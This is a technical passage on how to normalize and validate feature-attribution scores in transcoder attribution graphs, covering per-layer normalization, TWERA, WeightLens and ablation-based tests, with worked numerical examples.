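The same formulas work for features. Suppose the absolute effects of all the features in layer 3 add up to 11.6 logits, those in layer 20 to 40, and those in the whole model to 400:

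| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the logit | 2.32 | 4.0 |
| Share of its own layer's total | 20% | 10% |
| Share of the global total | 0.58% | 1.0% |

Global normalization divides both scores by the same number, which preserves their ratio. Per-layer normalization reverses the ranking because the scores in A's layer have a smaller total. It also makes every layer's scores add up to 100%, however little the layer affects the output. If a layer has only four features and each changes the logit by 0.001, each scores 25%.

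Lu and colleagues describe the per-layer version as robust to differences in scale between layers. It has the advantage of removing errors that affect a whole layer equally, such as attribution patching's low estimates in early layers or the leak in target propagation, but it also removes real differences between layers. A safer correction is to score a complete cut at each layer and divide by its total. The true total is the same at every layer, so any difference between the measured totals is an error.

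*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) computes the conductance of the whole hidden state at each token position in four language models, including GPT-2 and Llama-3-8B, then scales each layer's scores to add up to 1. The hidden states at all positions in a layer form a complete cut, and conductance gives every complete cut the same total. Normalizing each layer separately therefore scales every layer by the same factor, apart from numerical error.

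With it, they found that the share of the most recent fifth of the words rose from about 0.3 or 0.4 in early layers to nearly 1 in the last layer. The value in the last layer follows from the architecture, because after that layer only the final position can affect the next-token logit.

The sum over all layers counts many effects several times, so a global share isn't a share of the output. Adding more layers or features to the analysis also lowers every feature's percentage. Dividing by the output avoids both problems. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies relevance propagation to the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and takes the sum of the five highest logits as the output. It keeps every neuron that scores above 0.5% of that sum, regardless of layer.

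That threshold is the same for early and late neurons, but it changes if a constant is added to every logit. Adding 10 to each would raise the sum by 50 without changing the model's predictions, so a neuron would need an extra 0.25 logits to pass. Dividing by a logit difference avoids this problem, but the percentages become very large when the two logits are nearly equal.

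## How should contributions be normalized when averaged over many prompts?

The scores so far describe a single prompt where A and B are both on. Measuring how much A usually contributes to T requires averaging over many prompts, and that average depends on both how often A is on and how much it contributes when it is.

How often features are active also varies with depth. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain et al., 2025) analysed transcoders for Gemma-2-2B with about 16,000 features per layer. On an average token, 70 to 88 features are active in each of layers 0 to 7, but only 13 to 41 in each of layers 18 to 25, so an average early feature is active about two to seven times as often as an average late one. Some of this difference may come from the transcoders' training rather than from Gemma itself, but it affects any average over all tokens either way.

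### A rare source and a frequent one

Suppose that in a dataset of a million tokens, A is active on 100 and B on 10,000. Whenever they are active, A contributes 2.0 to T's pre-activation and B contributes 1.2, as they did on our prompt.

| Contribution to T | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over all tokens | 200 | 12,000 |
| Mean over all tokens | 0.0002 | 0.012 |
| Mean over tokens where the source is on | 2.0 | 1.2 |

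The first two rows always give the same ranking, because the mean divides both sums by one million. B is ahead by a factor of 60 in those rows, but A is ahead in the last row.

The sum is the right choice for finding which features supply most of T's input over the whole dataset. The mean over active tokens, in the last row, shows how strongly a feature acts when its subject comes up. A feature for a rare disease might determine the model's answer every time the disease is mentioned, and the sum could still rank it below a feature for commas. The mean also depends less on the choice of text. Doubling the number of texts about A's subject would double A's sum but leave its mean over active tokens about the same.

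### Virtual weights

One way to avoid the question of frequency is to leave the activations out. The direct contribution of a source $s$ to a target $t$ along the residual stream is $a_s\,(d_s\cdot e_t)/n_t$, and the part that stays the same on every prompt is the virtual weight:

$$V_{st} = d_s \cdot e_t$$

For a cross-layer transcoder, $d_s$ is the sum of all the decoder vectors the source uses to write before the target reads. The virtual weight excludes effects that pass through attention heads or other features.

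Virtual weights can reveal what a single prompt can't. Dunefsky and colleagues tried to infer what some GPT-2 small features do without looking at the text that activates them. For one layer-6 feature, the strongest virtual weights from layer 0 came from features for Eastern European and English surnames, so the layer-6 feature probably responds to surnames in general. This helped them correctly guess that a layer-8 feature activates on semicolons in citations such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

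In the example, A's virtual weight into T is 1 × 0.5 × 100 = 50, and B's is 15 × 0.1 × 100 = 150. Both numbers still depend on the features' arbitrary scales.

Fixing the scales doesn't remove interference. Millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so their vectors can't all be perpendicular, and nearly every pair has some virtual weight. Ameisen and colleagues point out that this weight can be large even between two features that never fire together. If it is positive, it has no effect, because the target stays off whenever the source is on. When the researchers listed the strongest virtual weights of a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the connected features had no clear relation to games.

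One remedy is to look only at features active in a narrow domain. Ameisen and colleagues gave their models all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept the features active on at least 10 of them, which left 2,931 in the 18-layer model. Most of the virtual weights between these features made sense. For example, features for particular operands connected to features for particular pairs of final digits, which connected to features for the sum. But even here, some pairs of features can never be active on the same prompt, such as a feature for a first operand of 36 and a feature for sums below 20.

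### Weighting by coactivation

The other remedy uses data on which features fire together. At each token where the target is on, take the source's contribution $a_s V_{st}$. Count it as zero elsewhere, and average over all tokens. This gives the expected residual attribution:

$$V^{\mathrm{ERA}}_{st} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_t>0)\,a_s\big]\,V_{st}$$

A positive weight between features that never fire together now correctly scores zero. However, the expectation equals the probability that the target is on, times the source's average activation when the target is on. A target that is rarely on therefore has low scores from all its sources, even if they drive it strongly.

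Ameisen and colleagues prefer a second version, target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA. It weights each token by the target's activation and divides by the target's mean activation:

$$V^{\mathrm{TWERA}}_{st} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\,a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\,V_{st}$$

TWERA weights by the target's activation because features with low activations often respond to a mixture of unrelated things. Dividing by the target's expected activation also removes the effect of how often the target fires. Tokens where the target is off add nothing to the numerator or the denominator, so TWERA is a weighted average of the source's contribution over the tokens where the target is on.

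Suppose T is on at 1,000 of the million tokens, always with an activation of 6, and that A is on at 90 of those tokens and B at 300. The published formulas leave out the normalization denominator, so this table adds it by dividing each virtual weight by 250:

| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual weight ÷ 250 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Expected residual attribution | 0.00018 | 0.00036 |
| TWERA | 0.18 | 0.36 |

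B's average is twice A's by both measures. The two measures differ by a factor of 1,000 because T is on at one token in 1,000. If another target were on 50 times as often as T and received the same average contributions when on, its expected residual attributions would be 50 times as large, but its TWERA values would be the same.

(To compare targets in different layers, one would divide each virtual weight by the average denominator in the target's layer.)

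TWERA removes the source's arbitrary scale but not the target's. If we rescale the source by $c$ and the target by $k$, the activations become $c\,a_s$ and $k\,a_t$, and the virtual weight becomes $(k/c)\,V_{st}$. The new score is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[k a_t\, c a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[k a_t]}\cdot\frac{k}{c}\,V_{st} \;=\; k\,V^{\mathrm{TWERA}}_{st}$$

Tripling T's encoder vector therefore raises the two scores to 0.54 and 1.08. The expected residual attribution also scales by $k$. Either score can rank the sources of one target, but in a list of the strongest connections in the whole model, targets with long encoder vectors would tend to rank higher. Giving every feature a decoder norm of 1 would remove this arbitrary scaling. Dividing by the target's average activation when it is on would also remove it, and A and B would then supply 3% and 6% of that average.

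### Problems with coactivation

When Ameisen and colleagues ranked the game feature's connections by TWERA, many of the unrelated features disappeared, and sensible ones, such as a feature for Ultimate frisbee, remained. But many connections with extremely small virtual weights also had high TWERA scores. Coactivation statistics can therefore dominate the ranking, so TWERA does more than filter out interference.

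For example, suppose feature C has an activation of 50 at every token in the dataset, and its virtual weight into T, divided by 250, is 0.01. That is a twentieth of A's, but C's TWERA is 0.5, higher than A's or B's. The score is correct as an average contribution, but C contributes the same 0.5 at the 999,000 tokens where T is off, so it acts like a bias and doesn't explain why T activates where it does. Subtracting each source's mean contribution over all tokens would reduce C's score to zero and hardly change the others, since A's mean is 0.0002 and B's is 0.012.

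Ameisen and colleagues also warn that TWERA handles inhibition badly. Suppose a source contributes −5 to T and always switches it off. The two features never fire together, so $\mathbb{E}[a_t a_s]$ and the score are both zero. A weaker inhibitor that only lowers T's activation would get a negative score, so the more effective inhibitor appears to matter less. Coactivation alone can't distinguish a negative weight that keeps a target off from a meaningless negative weight between unrelated features.

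TWERA, like the virtual weights it is based on, leaves out effects that pass through attention heads or other features. This probably lowers the scores of source features in early layers the most.

*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) tested TWERA on a toy model built to contain both useful weights and interference weights. The test kept the highest-scoring virtual weights, set the rest to zero and measured the loss. Raw virtual weights, TWERA and a gradient method all handled the interference weights poorly. The paper's own method, which learns its scores, did best, and at some settings the reduced model had a lower loss than the intact one. A method that learns which weights help on a metric has an advantage when it is evaluated on that metric, but the result still suggests that TWERA is a fairly crude filter.

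### Outliers in each layer's weights

Golimblevskaia and colleagues object that TWERA depends on the dataset used to compute it. Their method, WeightLens, starts from the weights alone. For each earlier layer, it takes the virtual weights from all of that layer's features to a given target and keeps those more than three standard deviations above their mean (a z-score above 3).

A z-score doesn't change when we rescale the target or double the length of every decoder vector in a source layer, because either change multiplies all the weights and their standard deviation by the same factor. It can change if we rescale only one source, so the decoder vectors need a common scaling convention.

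Suppose the virtual weights into T have a mean of zero, with a standard deviation of 10 for sources in layer 3 and 60 for sources in layer 20. A, in layer 3, has a weight of 50, so its z-score is 5 and it passes. B, in layer 20, has a weight of 150, so its z-score is 2.5 and it fails. A z-score, like a score divided by its layer's average, measures only how much a connection stands out within its own layer.

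Many connections would also pass by chance. If the weights were normally distributed, about 22 of a layer's roughly 16,000 features would have z-scores above 3. A target in layer 21, with 21 layers before it, would then have more than 450 outliers even if none of its connections were meaningful. For example, one of the strongest connections into a layer-21 feature for plant-dwelling insects came from a feature for questions and FAQ pages.

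WeightLens therefore adds a check. For each source that has passed so far, it takes the tokens that activate the source and runs each token by itself through the model to see whether the target activates. Some useful connections fail this check. For example, a layer-3 feature for Python plotting code has a strong connection from a layer-2 feature for words such as "plots" and "plotted", but none of these words activates the layer-3 feature without context. Golimblevskaia and colleagues say that the weights alone aren't enough to determine whether that connection matters.

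The check produced descriptions for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. In Gemma and Llama, the share was highest in the early layers and dropped in the middle layers, where more features depend on context. A map built this way would therefore explain more of the early features than the middle ones, regardless of their relative importance.

### Dividing by occurrences and by the target's typical size

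Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, normalize for both the source's frequency and the target's scale. Their units are pieces of the model's own weight matrices instead of transcoder features. They write each matrix as a sum of subcomponents, each of which has one vector that reads and one that writes:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top}$$

A subcomponent's activation is the dot product of $V_c$ with the matrix's input. There is no ReLU, so the activation can be negative and is rarely exactly zero. A second network predicts the subcomponent's causal importance $g$ at each token, from 0 to 1, where 0 means that removing the subcomponent would not affect the output.

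The contribution of a source to a target is the source's activation times the gradient, multiplied by $g_s$. Bushnaq and colleagues add this up over the dataset and divide twice:

$$\hat A_{s\to t} = \frac{\displaystyle\sum g_s\,a_s\,\frac{\partial a_t}{\partial a_s}}{\Big(\displaystyle\sum g_s\Big)\cdot \mathrm{RMS}(a_t)}$$

Dividing by the sum of $g_s$ turns the total into an average per occurrence. If $g_s$ is 1 where the source matters and 0 elsewhere, the sum counts the tokens where it matters, as in the last row of the table for A and B. If $g_s$ takes values in between, the result is a weighted average. For example, a contribution of 4 with $g_s = 1$ and a contribution of 2 with $g_s = 0.5$ average to (4 × 1 + 2 × 0.5)/(1 + 0.5) ≈ 3.3.

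The second divisor, which TWERA lacks, is the target's root-mean-square activation over all tokens. Rescaling the target by $k$ multiplies both its gradient and its root-mean-square activation by $k$, so the score stays the same.

Signed contributions can cancel when summed. One subcomponent in the paper has positive activations on function words, such as "the", and negative activations on content words. A source that strengthens it in both cases might contribute +3 at one token and −3 at another, which add up to zero. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore also compute a version with the absolute value of the target's activation, in which both contributions count as +3. Contributions can still cancel in this version, although they describe it as ignoring sign. A source that moves the target's activation away from zero at one token and towards zero at another might get +3 and −3. Summing the absolute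 values of the contributions themselves would avoid this.

They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, which is too shallow to show how well the normalization works for sources as far apart as A and B.

### Adapting the method to transcoder features

Transcoder features have no causal importance value, but one can instead count the tokens where the source feature is active. This counts even a very small activation as a full occurrence, so it may be better to count only activations above some fraction of the feature's usual value. Sign changes are less of a problem than for subcomponents, because a feature's activation is never negative and its virtual weight is fixed. Its contribution along the residual stream therefore has the same sign at every token, and only contributions through attention heads can change sign between prompts.

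The target's ReLU matters more. The gradient of T's activation is zero wherever T is off, so a score that uses this gradient misses strong inhibitors, just as TWERA does. A score that uses T's pre-activation instead includes them.

The root-mean-square also needs adjusting, because a sparse feature is off at most tokens. If a target is on at a fraction $p$ of tokens, its root-mean-square over all tokens is only $\sqrt{p}$ times its root-mean-square when on. T has an activation of 6 at one token in 1,000, so its root-mean-square over all tokens is 0.19. Suppose a target U is on at one token in ten, also with an activation of 6, and A contributes 2.0 to each of them per occurrence:

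| A's contribution of 2.0, divided by | Into T | Into U |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square over all tokens | 10.5 | 1.05 |
| Root-mean-square when the target is on | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The first row makes A look ten times as important to T as to U, purely because T is rarer. The second row removes that difference, and its values mean that A supplies a third of the target's usual activation. B's contribution of 1.2 to T would score 0.2. Unlike the z-scores, these scores keep the ratio between A's and B's contributions even though the two features are in different layers.

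Through attention heads, a source at one position can contribute to a target at many later positions. Bushnaq and colleagues sum the contributions over all these pairs of positions but divide only by the number of times the source occurs. A feature that contributes at ten later tokens can therefore score ten times as high as one that contributes at a single token. This makes sense for measuring the total effect of an occurrence, but it also means that scores can rise with text length.

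If the target is the model's loss, contributions don't need to be divided by the target's size. One can remove each feature, measure the increase in loss, and average it over the tokens where the feature was active. Multiplying this average by the feature's firing frequency gives the average increase over all tokens, which could again give a frequent feature a much higher score than a rare one.

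## How can a normalization be tested against interventions?

Dividing by a feature's occurrences or by a target's typical size puts scores in the same unit, but it doesn't guarantee that the feature with the higher score has a larger effect in the model. To check that, researchers change a feature, run the model again and compare the result with the score. A score that is biased against early features can still do well if the test pools features from all layers.

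### Ablating every feature on 20 prompts

Ameisen and colleagues tested influence in two ways. The first was the ablation test on 20 prompts. They measured the effect of ablating a feature as the KL divergence between the model's output distributions with and without the ablation, which is zero if the two are identical and grows as they move apart. They then correlated the logarithm of this divergence with the logarithm of each score. Influence predicted a feature's effect better than direct contribution to the logit did, and activation did worst. The paper plots the average correlations, but its text gives only their order.

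The second test measured effects on other features. After each ablation, they recorded how much the activation of every later feature changed, as a fraction of its original value, ignoring the sign because influence has none. The Spearman (rank) correlation between a source's influence on a target and this relative change was 0.72. In the three examples they plotted, few pairs had high influence but no ablation effect, or low influence but a large effect.

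The logarithms in the first test make sense because the KL divergence isn't proportional to the change in the logits. Suppose an ablation changes one token's logit by a small amount $\delta$, and the token has probability $p$. Then

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,p(1-p)\,\delta^2$$

Doubling the effect on the logit quadruples the divergence, which gives a straight line with a slope of 2 when both axes are logarithmic. A score proportional to $\delta$ can therefore have a correlation of 1, but so can a score proportional to $\delta^3$. The test shows whether higher scores go with larger effects, but not whether a score of 2 means twice the effect of a score of 1.

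A high correlation in one model may not hold in another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared attribution patching with activation patching in two models that control robots. The Pearson correlation was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 in π0.5.

The choice of features to test also matters. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) compared edge weights with observed changes in the target's pre-activation on 300 conversations, and found substantial agreement for all three kinds of autoencoder it tried. It used the 40 strongest edges between layers in each graph. This is a fair test of the edges a researcher would look at first, but it can't detect edges with low weights but large effects.

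### High correlations from biased scores

Suppose a score is exactly right in layer 20 but gives every layer-3 feature half the score it should have:

| | Scores | Ablation effects |
|---|---|---|
| Four features in layer 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2, 4, 6, 8 |
| Four features in layer 20 | 6, 20, 30, 40 | 6, 20, 30, 40 |

The Pearson correlation over all eight features is 0.996, even though the layer-3 feature with a score of 4 has a larger effect than the layer-20 feature with a score of 6. The correlation is high because the layer-20 scores cover a much wider range, so a twofold error among the small scores hardly affects it.

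The pooled correlation can also be high when the score ranks features in the wrong order within each layer. Suppose two layer-3 features have scores of 1 and 2 and effects of 2 and 1, while two layer-20 features have scores of 11 and 12 and effects of 12 and 11. The pooled correlation is 0.98, entirely because both scores and effects are larger in layer 20 than in layer 3.

The two tests by Ameisen and colleagues don't rule out either problem, because they combine features from all layers into one correlation. Influence could be the best of the three scores and still be too low for every feature in layer 3.

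### Fitting each layer separately

A stricter test would fit a separate line for each layer $\ell$. If feature $i$ has score $S_i$ and ablation effect $E_i$, the model is

$$E_i = \alpha_\ell + \beta_\ell\,S_i + \text{error}$$

The score is comparable across layers if the intercept $\alpha_\ell$ and slope $\beta_\ell$ are about the same in each. In the example with eight features, the slope is 2 in layer 3 and 1 in layer 20, so one would have to double the layer-3 scores before comparing them with the layer-20 scores. A layer with a large intercept contains features that matter even though their scores are near zero, perhaps because they work by redirecting attention.

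If the effect is a KL divergence and both axes are logarithmic, the same bias appears in the intercept instead. Halving a layer's scores leaves its slope at 2 and raises its intercept by $\log 4$.

A signed effect, such as the change in a logit difference, is better than the KL divergence, which can't distinguish a feature that supports the answer from one that opposes it. Probabilities are a poor choice when the model is confident. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that measuring effects as a binary probability gave every layer exactly the same score, because the softmax was saturated. Features on the same prompt also share many later features, so the uncertainty in each slope should come from resampling whole prompts rather than individual features.

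Marks and colleagues came fairly close to such a test. They plotted estimated effects against exact ones for autoencoder features and errors at individual token positions in 30 prompts, and found that attribution patching underestimated effects in the early layers of Pythia-70M. They describe the pattern in words but don't report a fitted slope for each layer. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also found attribution patching less reliable in GPT-2 small's first MLP and residual stream, so the problem isn't specific to Pythia.

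By contrast, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* fits a single line to all the connections, with a slope of 0.53. That slope could describe every layer equally well or be an average of a steep slope in early layers and a shallow one in late layers.

A simpler version of the test requires no fitting. One can pair features that have the same score, one from layer 3 and one from layer 20, and ablate each feature separately. If the layer-3 features have larger effects on average, their scores are too low relative to those of the layer-20 features.

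Many studies use the reverse design, which keeps the layers the same and varies the scores. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* compares each set of chosen features with a random set that has the same number of features in every layer. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) ablated sets of attention heads that supposedly cause social bias, and none of them reduced unfair answers relative to ten random draws from the same layers. This design is a good control for whether a score picks the right components within each layer, but it can't show whether the score is fair between layers, since both sets have the same mix of layers.

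The target tokens also need to match. *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade As Depth Specialization* (2026) describes a difference between depths that came almost entirely from predictions of whitespace. In the other four groups of target tokens, the estimated difference was zero or negative. If layer-3 features were tested mostly on one kind of token and layer-20 features on another, a difference in their slopes might come from the tokens rather than the layers.

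### How large should the intervention be?

An intervention, like a score, requires a choice of scale. It can set an activation to zero, multiply it by a factor, add a vector of fixed length along the feature's decoder vector, or add a vector whose length is a fixed fraction of the stream's norm. The table applies all four to features A and B, assuming each effect is proportional to the size of the change. In the example, A's write of length 10 contributes 2.32 logits and B's write of length 30 contributes 4.0.

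| Intervention | Change to the stream, A | Change to the stream, B | Effect on the logit, A | Effect on the logit, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set activation to zero | 10 | 30 | 2.32 | 4.0 |
| Multiply activation by −1 | 20 | 60 | 4.64 | 8.0 |
| Add a vector of length 10 | 10 | 10 | 2.32 | 1.33 |
| Add 10% of the stream's norm | 5 | 20 | 1.16 | 2.67 |

B has the larger effect in three rows, and A has the larger effect in the row with the fixed length. The first two rows give the same ratio because multiplying an activation by $M$ changes the write by $1-M$ times its original length. These two rows measure how much the feature matters on this prompt, so they are the right test for a contribution score. The last two rows measure how sensitive the model is to a direction, and one could run those tests even on a prompt where the feature is off.

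A vector of fixed length also has a different size relative to the stream at each depth. Adding a vector of length 10 changes the stream by 20% of its length in layer 3 but by only 5% in layer 20. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) rescaled its steering vectors to the same length at four depths in four models to test whether vectors extracted from multiple-choice questions push the model towards a meaning or towards the option that had a particular index during extraction. The effect of the meaning was stronger halfway through the model, but the effect of the index was stronger at later depths. Because the lengths matched, longer vectors can't explain this change, but in a model whose stream grows with depth, the later vectors were still smaller relative to the stream.

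When Ameisen and colleagues compare cross-layer with per-layer transcoders, they scale each perturbation of a layer-5 feature so that it changes layer 6 by a constant proportion of its magnitude. They do this because their error measure depends on the size of the perturbation.

In their steering experiments, they follow a looser rule for choosing steering factors, which they describe as somewhat ad hoc. They often had to set features to negative multiples of their original activation before the model's prediction changed meaningfully. In the "DAG" example, reversing the feature that promotes an A in the right place had only a minor effect on the logit, but multiplying it by −5 did have an effect. This feature is the only one in its group, while the corresponding group for D has six, and it acts on the logit through other features.

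They suspect that large factors are necessary because an intervention captures only part of the mechanism. That may be right, but large factors also make the result harder to interpret. Multiplying A's activation by −5 changes the stream by 60 units in a layer where the stream's total length is 50. Such a stream probably never occurs in normal use, and the model's response to it is weak evidence of what A's original write of length 10 was doing. The experiment can show that a path exists and the direction in which it changes the output, but it can't confirm the size of a contribution.

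### Activation plateaus

The table is based on the assumption that effects are proportional to the size of the change. In real models, small changes often have almost no effect, while slightly larger ones have a large effect.

In an interim report on activation plateaus, Stefan Heimersheim took the residual stream near the start of GPT-2 small, rotated it in a random direction while keeping its length constant, and measured the KL divergence at the output. The divergence barely changed until the angle reached about 40°, which moves the end of the vector by 68% of its length. Part of the flat start is expected, because KL divergence grows with the square of a small effect. But there was no such plateau when he started from random vectors instead of real activations.

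If each write is perpendicular to the rest of the stream, removing A's turns the stream in layer 3 by about 11.5°, and removing B's turns the stream in layer 20 by about 8.6°. Both angles are well below 40°, but removing the features could still have an effect, because the 40° applies to random directions. Heimersheim found that turning the stream towards another real activation had an effect at a smaller angle. He later became less confident in that comparison, because much of the difference might come from the choice of baseline.

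The follow-up work supports his caution. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) used more realistic baselines, and the reconstruction errors of sparse autoencoders no longer looked abnormally harmful. It also found that GPT-2 small is more sensitive to features from autoencoders with fewer active features per token. If that holds elsewhere, differences in sparsity could make the same perturbation look weaker in one layer than in another. For example, the Gemma-2-2B transcoders have several times as many active features in early layers as in late ones.

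*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski et al., 2024) describes regions where small changes to the activations hardly affect the output, with high sensitivity at the boundaries. These regions become more distinct as training progresses and as models get larger, so plateaus are unlikely to be specific to GPT-2 small. *Activation plateaus where and how they emerge*, a 2025 LessWrong post, reports a similar pattern when activations are moved gradually from one input's values to another's. Very little changes downstream for most of the way, except for a sudden transition somewhere in the middle.

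A linear score uses the slope at the starting point, which can therefore be a poor guide to the effect of removing a feature. If the ablation crosses a boundary, the gradient underestimates the effect. This might be one reason why attribution patching gives low estimates in early layers, where a change passes through more nonlinear steps. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* found a similar difference between layers in LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model. Its shallow layers were insensitive to the strength of the intervention, while the effect of deep layers rose steadily with it.

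One can check for this by removing a feature in steps. With T's threshold at 4, removing half of A's write lowers the logit by 1.16, as the gradient predicts, but removing all of it switches T off and lowers the logit by 5.55. Testing only one of these strengths would not reveal the jump.

It's also safer to subtract a feature's write from the real stream than to replace the stream with an autoencoder's reconstruction. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial activations out of autoencoder features and found that they lack the plateaus around real activations. A model running on reconstructions may therefore respond to small changes that would otherwise have little effect.

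### Which layers to patch

A cross-layer transcoder feature writes to many layers, so it is unclear what ablating it should mean. Subtracting its write at every layer during a normal run of the model can count an effect twice. Suppose a feature writes to layers 2 and 3, and the model's layer-3 output depends on its layer-2 output. Subtracting the layer-2 write already lowers the layer-3 output, and subtracting the layer-3 write lowers it again.

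Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They choose a range of layers and calculate in advance what each MLP output in that range would be with the feature's write changed. They then hold the MLP outputs at those values and let the model run normally after the last layer of the range, keeping attention patterns fixed throughout. Inside the range, only the feature's own write changes the MLP outputs, so no effect is counted twice, but the method misses any response by later features inside the range.

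The measured effect therefore depends on where the range ends. For example, suppose a hypothetical cross-layer feature X writes to layers 3 and 12. Each write contributes 1 logit directly, and the layer-3 write also activates a layer-8 feature that contributes another 2 logits.

| Patched layers | Direct effect | Effect through layer 8 | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 7 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 to 11 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
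| 3 to 12 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

No range gives the full effect of 4. A short range leaves out the second write, while a long one prevents the layer-8 feature from responding. In the "DAG" example, Ameisen and colleagues expected the effect of the "Analytics" features to level off before layer 13 and then shrink as the range grew, because the features that pass on their signal start at that layer.

The case studies usually test several end layers and report the one with the largest effect. For X, that would be 3. This is reasonable for showing that a mechanism exists, but it makes the effects harder to compare, because an early feature has more possible end layers than a late one and so has more chances to get a high value by accident.

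The test that gave the correlation of 0.72 instead used a fixed range, from the source's own layer to two layers later, which biases it in the other direction. In the 18-layer model, the test changes a layer-1 feature's writes in only three of the 17 layers it can write to, but it changes a layer-16 feature's writes in both of the layers available to it. The intervention therefore removes all of the late feature's write but perhaps only a small part of the early one's. A layer-by-layer fit of these results could show different slopes even if influence were perfectly fair.

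Constrained patching also makes some agreement automatic, because it freezes attention as direct contributions do. Ameisen and colleagues point out that direct interactions are nearly certain to pass the test, and must pass if the patched range ends at the target's layer. Only the effects that travel through other features are in doubt. It would be useful to know the correlation for pairs of features too far apart for the direct effect to dominate.

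Their alternative, iterative patching, recalculates the features inside the range so that they can respond. This would include X's effect through layer 8. But it repeatedly encodes and decodes the stream, and the errors from each step can build up.

### Perturbing the replacement model

One can test the whole replacement model, in which transcoder features replace the MLPs, instead of testing one score at a time. The usual check is whether it predicts the same tokens as the original. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that its replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model chose the same most likely token as the original 98.7% of the time. But matching outputs doesn't show that the two models work the same way. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that a replacement should also respond to perturbations as the original does, though the measures it names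 for this, KL divergence and top-token agreement, still compare outputs.

Checking the output on the original prompt can't test the version of the replacement model used for attribution graphs, because Ameisen and colleagues add the reconstruction errors back as constants, which makes that output exactly right by construction. They therefore perturbed this model and the original transformer in the same way and compared the resulting changes in the residual stream, layer by layer. The perturbations were random directions, features' encoder vectors, and changes to earlier features. They consider changes to earlier features the most realistic, since random directions may have little to do with what the model uses, and encoder vectors are the directions to which the replacement model is most sensitive.

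One layer after the perturbation, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. If the error is relative to the squared length of the true change, a predicted change that is $k$ times as long has an error of

$$1 - 2k\cos\theta + k^2$$

With a cosine of 0.8 and $k = 1$, this gives 0.4, so the reported numbers are what one would get from changes of the right size in a slightly wrong direction. (A $k$ of 0.6 would give 0.4 as well.)

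Further from the perturbation, the predicted direction became gradually less accurate and the predicted size became very inaccurate, especially for transcoders with more features. With a cosine of 0.5 and $k = 3$, for example, the error would be 7, compared with 1 for predicting no change. Per-layer transcoders had similar cosines and a lower squared error after one layer, but in the largest ones the errors then built up slightly faster.

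Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the sizes go wrong because the replacement model freezes its normalization denominators. Suppose the stream that T reads has length 250, and someone adds a vector of the same length that is at right angles to the stream and points along T's encoder vector. With a frozen denominator, the added vector contributes 100 × 250/250 = 100 to T. In the real model, the stream's length rises to 354, so the added vector contributes only 71, and the contribution of everything else in the stream falls to 71% of what it was. Doubling the added vector would double its frozen contribution to 200, but its real contribution could never exceed 100, however long the added vector is.

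Such errors multiply from layer to layer. If the replacement model overestimated every layer's response by 10%, a perturbation would be 21% too large after two layers and about five times its true size after 17. Predictions about A's effect on the output are therefore much less reliable than predictions about B's, even if the graph describes each step almost equally well.

The comparison also weights every direction in the stream equally, although the output depends on only some of them. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) removed segments of prompts and followed the resulting change through the layers. The change reached its full size within about the first tenth of the model's depth, then stayed roughly constant. The part aligned with the output was small for the first half, then grew by a factor of 10 to 100 in the last 30% of the layers. The overall change in the middle layers could match closely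 between two models even if the small part that later determines the logits differs, so a test of output scores has to follow the change to the output.
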